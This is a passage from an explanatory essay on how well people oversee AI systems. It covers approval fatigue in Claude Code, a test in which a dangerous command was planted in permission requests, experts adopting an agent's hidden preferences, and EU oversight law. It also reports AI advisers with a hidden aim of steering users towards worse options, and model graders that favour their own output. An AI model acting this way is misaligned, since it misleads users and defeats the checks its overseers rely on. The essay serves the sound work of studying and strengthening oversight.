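Her catch rate may also fall without any such lesson, because people are bad at finding things that rarely appear. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

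All ten errors could also fall on one group of 100 applicants, such as people with irregular earnings. The system would then be right 99% of the time overall, but only 90% for that group and 100% for everyone else. After the review, 4 of the 100 would still have a wrong decision, and if the reviewer stopped rejecting the system's decisions, all 10 would. At 50 cases a day, she would see about five members of the group daily and one wrong decision every two days, which is too few for her to notice a pattern, even if she never thought of the system as neutral.

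### How often people approve an agent's actions

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approved 93% of these requests and describes an "approval fatigue" in which people stop paying close attention. By August, users were approving 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026).

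Most commands are safe, so a high approval rate measures deference no better than a high agreement rate in court does. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. The same system produced both the plans and the commands, so a general belief in its objectivity can't explain why people treated them so differently. Users see a plan once, in ordinary language, and it concerns what they want done, whereas requests to run commands interrupt them dozens of times a day. Users may have rejected many sound plans simply because they didn't like them.

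To measure how well people catch dangerous actions, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was a coding study. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the command in a permission request with a clearly dangerous one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only 6 that the checker missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

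The testers worked in a test environment and had nothing of their own to lose, and people may be more careful with their own files. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, which it published when it made automated checking the default. Still, a catch rate of 13.6% is very low for a clearly dangerous command. A biased recommendation is usually harder to spot, so there is little reason to expect tired reviewers to catch bias more often, though nobody has run the same test with biased recommendations.

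Experience changes how people supervise. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* reports that new users let Claude Code run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, according to The Greek Courier's reproduction of the same company research (*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, 2026).

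The interruptions suggest that at least some experienced users stop checking every step and watch for trouble instead, although the approvals alone would suggest that experience makes people complacent. This may be a sensible use of limited attention, or they may catch only the problems that are easy to see. The usage data aren't enough to tell which, because they don't show how many harmful actions went unnoticed.

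### When the overseer cannot easily check the answer

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The researchers had prepared the figures themselves and inserted errors. Participants caught 82% of the misspelled or invented numbers and about 77% of those from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught only 31% of the errors that could be spotted only by understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions.

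As agents improve, they will probably make fewer errors that anyone can find by looking at a table, so a larger share of the remaining errors will take expertise to find. This suggests that overseers could get worse at catching errors even as the number of errors falls, though it extrapolates from one task and a group of online workers.

About 1,200 of the participants had answered questions about their attitudes to AI a week earlier. Sceptics were more accurate than enthusiasts, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong figures. This is some evidence that people's general beliefs about AI affect how well they check its output. However, the survey measured how much people liked AI and automation, not how objective they thought these were, and sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways.

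Scepticism was also unusually useful here, because four of the seven figures that counted towards a participant's results were wrong. Sceptics also rejected more correct figures, which matters more when errors are rare. If greater suspicion led the benefits reviewer to catch 7 errors instead of 6, but raised her rate of wrongful rejections from 5% to 8%, she would make about 30 more wrongful rejections.

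Some ordinary management methods made little difference. Offering a bonus to the most accurate participants did not improve performance. People who had to supply the right number whenever they rejected a figure made fewer rejections. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy did not suffer. Participants who saw three wrong figures at the start were no more suspicious afterwards than those who saw three right ones. This differs from what Dietvorst and colleagues found, perhaps because these participants had to recognise the mistakes for themselves.

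Experts may be better at overseeing AI systems. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals did the same data-science task with an AI agent. Those who delegated more completed more of the task but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts were more likely to slow down to examine the agent's work. In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic similarly found that people who knew the subject recovered more easily from the agent's errors.

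But expertise may be less useful when the agent has made no error. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the study of whether one thing causes another, to use Claude Code to assess an advisory programme for farmers. Four steps in the analysis involved a choice between two defensible options, and a coin toss secretly decided which one the agent would favour. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) ("Experts follow the agent without noticing"), the agent had instructions to stay honest and to change its view if the data clearly contradicted it.

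The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time. If 86% choose an option when the agent favours it and 14% when it favours the alternative, the agent's effect is

86 − 14 = 72 percentage points

which matches the researchers' estimate. On the final recommendation, whether to expand the programme or end it, the agent's preference moved people by only 17 points, and this could have been chance (p = 0.069). However, its preferences on the technical steps and the recommendation together correctly predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. An overseer who concentrates on the final decision may therefore find that earlier technical choices have largely settled it.

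When the specialists justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. As with the judge in the Loomis case, their accounts do not reliably show what influenced them.

This does not show that the specialists saw the agent as neutral, because nobody received the same arguments from a human colleague, who might have been just as persuasive. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, reports that neither experience nor trust in AI reliably changed the effect, though a trial with 50 people could easily miss a modest difference. The specialists also had good reason to rely on the agent. Serious flaws appeared in 55% of the analyses done without AI, compared with 6% of those done with it.

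Both options were defensible, so following the agent was not over-reliance as defined earlier, but it could still spread a bias. One choice listed in *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) was whether to weight farms by output or count them equally. An agent that always weighted by output would favour programmes that work on large farms, even if all its calculations were correct. Analysts working alone would presumably differ, and their preferences would partly cancel out. If thousands of them used the same agent, they might all favour the same option. The trial did not test this, but the researchers warn that it could create an apparent consensus.

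Users' satisfaction would not reveal that an AI is biased. *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) describes an experiment with 233 people in which some AI advisers had a hidden aim of steering users towards a worse option. These advisers multiplied the odds of users preferring a worse option by about 5 to 8, depending on the adviser and the type of decision. In the financial scenarios, 79% to 87% of participants still called them helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser.

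### Giving the overseer arguments on both sides

If an agent's persuasive reasons are part of the problem, a second AI could argue the opposite case. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues tested this idea with people in all the roles. Judges answered questions about a story they had not read, after hearing from people who had. They were right 84% of the time when two debaters argued for opposing answers, and 74% when they heard from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

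Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% without help. The debaters could quote the story, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. The judges could therefore test a claim, which a person overseeing an AI agent may be unable to do.

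In a later experiment, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues had people judge claims about COVID-19, on which they had strong opinions, after either a debate between two AI systems or advice from one. Debate raised accuracy by about 10% overall, but judges with mainstream beliefs gained more (15.2%) than those sceptical of mainstream views (4.7%). Prior beliefs therefore affect how much a debate helps, much as they affect which scores people accept.

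Debate could also make a machine look less neutral, because the overseer sees two systems draw opposite conclusions from the same facts. None of these experiments measured whether it does. Debate seems to work only if one of the models argues for the right answer. If both had learned to treat irregular earnings as a sign of fraud, they might argue about the details of an applicant's case without either disputing that assumption.

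Another approach is to have an AI list possible mistakes and let a person judge them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise computer code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but it also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer false ones. This is encouraging for overseers who mostly see correct work, since the benefits reviewer's main problem was the number of false alarms.

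### When another AI does the checking

A person can't read everything that thousands of agents produce, so developers also use AI systems to grade the work of other AI systems. An AI grader can look more objective than the system it checks because it usually gives a number, applies the same written criteria to every output and has no obvious stake in the result. An overseer might also treat its grade as an independent second opinion, although both systems may come from the same company or even be the same model.

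*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and applied the standards it expects of people. The follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), reports that none of six recent models met the employee standard on any task. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, so an employer that let them grade themselves could think they were ready to replace its staff when they were not.

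Earlier research suggests a reason for this preference. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), by Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng, found that language models rated their own summaries above others that people considered equally good. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own text better, the preference grew stronger. The features that make a text likely to come from a model may also lead that model to rate it highly.

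In hiring, this preference could disadvantage a group. If an AI screener favours applications written with the help of the same model, applicants who can't afford that model or choose not to use it will get lower scores. The screener would have applied the same rule to everyone, so a recruiter might well see the ranking as neutral.

Another danger is that a grader may share a blind spot with the system it checks. Suppose the grader misses 11% of errors, as Anthropic's checker missed 11% of dangerous commands. If its misses were unrelated to the causes of the ten wrong benefit decisions, it would approve about one of them on average. But if all ten came from an assumption the grader shares, it could approve all of them, and the overseer would see ten decisions that had apparently passed an independent check.

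These results don't show that human review is better in general, since the testers caught so few dangerous commands. But an AI check needs to be tested on the particular mistakes it is supposed to find. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its monitoring had flagged, and found a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated checker. This is weaker evidence than the test with planted commands, because a model graded the harm and users were not randomly assigned to the two modes.

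No one has shown that people defer more to an AI grader than to a human one because the AI seems neutral. A fair test would show all reviewers the same output with the same grade, but tell some that the grade came from a person, some that it came from a different AI, and some that it came from the model that produced the output. If reviewers saw AI graders as impartial, they might defer to both AI graders equally, even though one was grading its own work.

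### The European rule on human oversight

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and policing, so the rule would cover an agent that screened job applicants but not one that only wrote ordinary software. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. The design must also help them remain aware of what the Act calls "automation bias".

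The rule was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed it to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Naming automation bias in a law is unusual, but awareness is one of the weaker defences against it, as the Joint Research Centre's trial with recruiters and bankers suggests. Article 14's requirements on stopping and reversing the system may help more, if overseers have the time and authority to use them. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, the article goes further and generally requires two people to confirm each match separately before anyone acts on it. Two reviewers who each caught 60% of errors would together catch

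1 − (0.4 × 0.4) = 84%

if their mistakes were unrelated. If they missed the same subtle errors, the second would add little.

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that called for human oversight and concluded that people mostly cannot do what these policies require. Such policies can therefore make a flawed tool seem acceptable, since officials can say that a person always makes the final decision. They also allow the agency and the tool's maker to shift responsibility to that person.

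A fatal accident in 2018 illustrates both points. An Uber test car in Arizona had been driving itself for almost 20 minutes when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg. It alerted the safety driver only 0.2 seconds before the collision, according to The Parliament Magazine. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Investigators found that she had been watching her phone, so she was partly to blame. But a company that asks someone to watch a machine that nearly always works should expect their attention to wander.

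The court and child welfare studies show that Green's first conclusion is not true everywhere. Allegheny County's staff kept most of the score's racial disparity out of their decisions, and the Dane County judge probably did better than the tool alone would have. His second point does not depend on oversight always failing. An agency that cites human review as its safeguard against bias should know whether the review works for its own tool and staff, and most agencies have not tested it.

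Green proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, agencies should have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the planned oversight works, subject to public review. The article in The Parliament Magazine, written before the AI Act was passed, called for mandatory randomised trials of human oversight and argued that nobody should deploy a system in its current form if overseers cannot prevent its biases. The trials in Dane County and Colorado show that such tests are feasible. Testing oversight of a system that is wrong once in a hundred cases would require much larger trials, unless the researchers planted errors.

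### What could help overseers

Asking child welfare teams in Douglas County to form their own judgement before they saw the AI's output seemed to help them resist scores they disagreed with. This approach may work less well against an agent that argues. In the trial by Herdağdelen and colleagues, specialists who had already taken a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed. That result weakens the researchers' suggestion, reported by IT之家, that an agent should ask for the user's view first. They also suggest that the agent should present the best case for both options, which fits the results on debate better.

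A reviewer who cannot do the task has no answer of her own to record first. She could still write down what a good answer must contain before seeing the output, such as equal treatment of small and large farms, and then check the output against that. This is a reasonable extension of the idea, but it is untested.

Planting known errors among the real outputs has better support in arithmetic. If an agency added 100 wrong decisions to the 1,000 benefit cases and the reviewer still caught 60% of errors, she would make 66 justified rejections and 49.5 needless ones:

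66 / (66 + 49.5) ≈ 0.57

More than half of her rejections would now be right, so she would no longer learn from experience to stop rejecting decisions. The planted errors would also help the agency measure her catch rate more precisely. Catching 6 real errors out of 10 is compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%, whereas catching 60 planted ones out of 100 narrows the range to about 50% to 70%. The agency would have to remove the planted decisions before they affected anyone. It would also have to make them resemble the real errors, because a reviewer who learned to spot crude fakes could have a high catch rate while still missing the bias.

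Since reviewers handle one case at a time, someone else has to compare outcomes by group. How an agency picks cases for this audit matters as much as how many it picks. Checking 100 of the 1,000 benefit decisions at random would find one error on average, with about a 35% chance of finding none. If the auditors instead checked 50 cases from the affected group and 50 from everyone else, they would find about five errors, all in the affected group, and the chance of finding none would fall below one in a thousand. But auditors have to suspect the right group in advance, and they need records of who belongs to it, which some agencies do not keep.

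The same audit should compare the AI's original decisions with the decisions after review. If the AI's error rate is 10% for one group and 0% for the other, and review lowers the 10% to 4%, the overseer has cut the gap from ten points to four. If the overseer catches errors only for applicants who write good complaints, the overall error rate may fall while the gap between groups grows.

Employers could also judge overseers by the errors they catch and the correct outputs they reject, rather than by how often they agree with the system or how fast they work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI developers publish figures on how well they oversee their own agents, and the company plans to let outside evaluators verify such figures. A published approval rate would reveal little, but the share of planted errors that overseers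 catch, reported separately for early and late in the working day, would show whether they were still paying attention.
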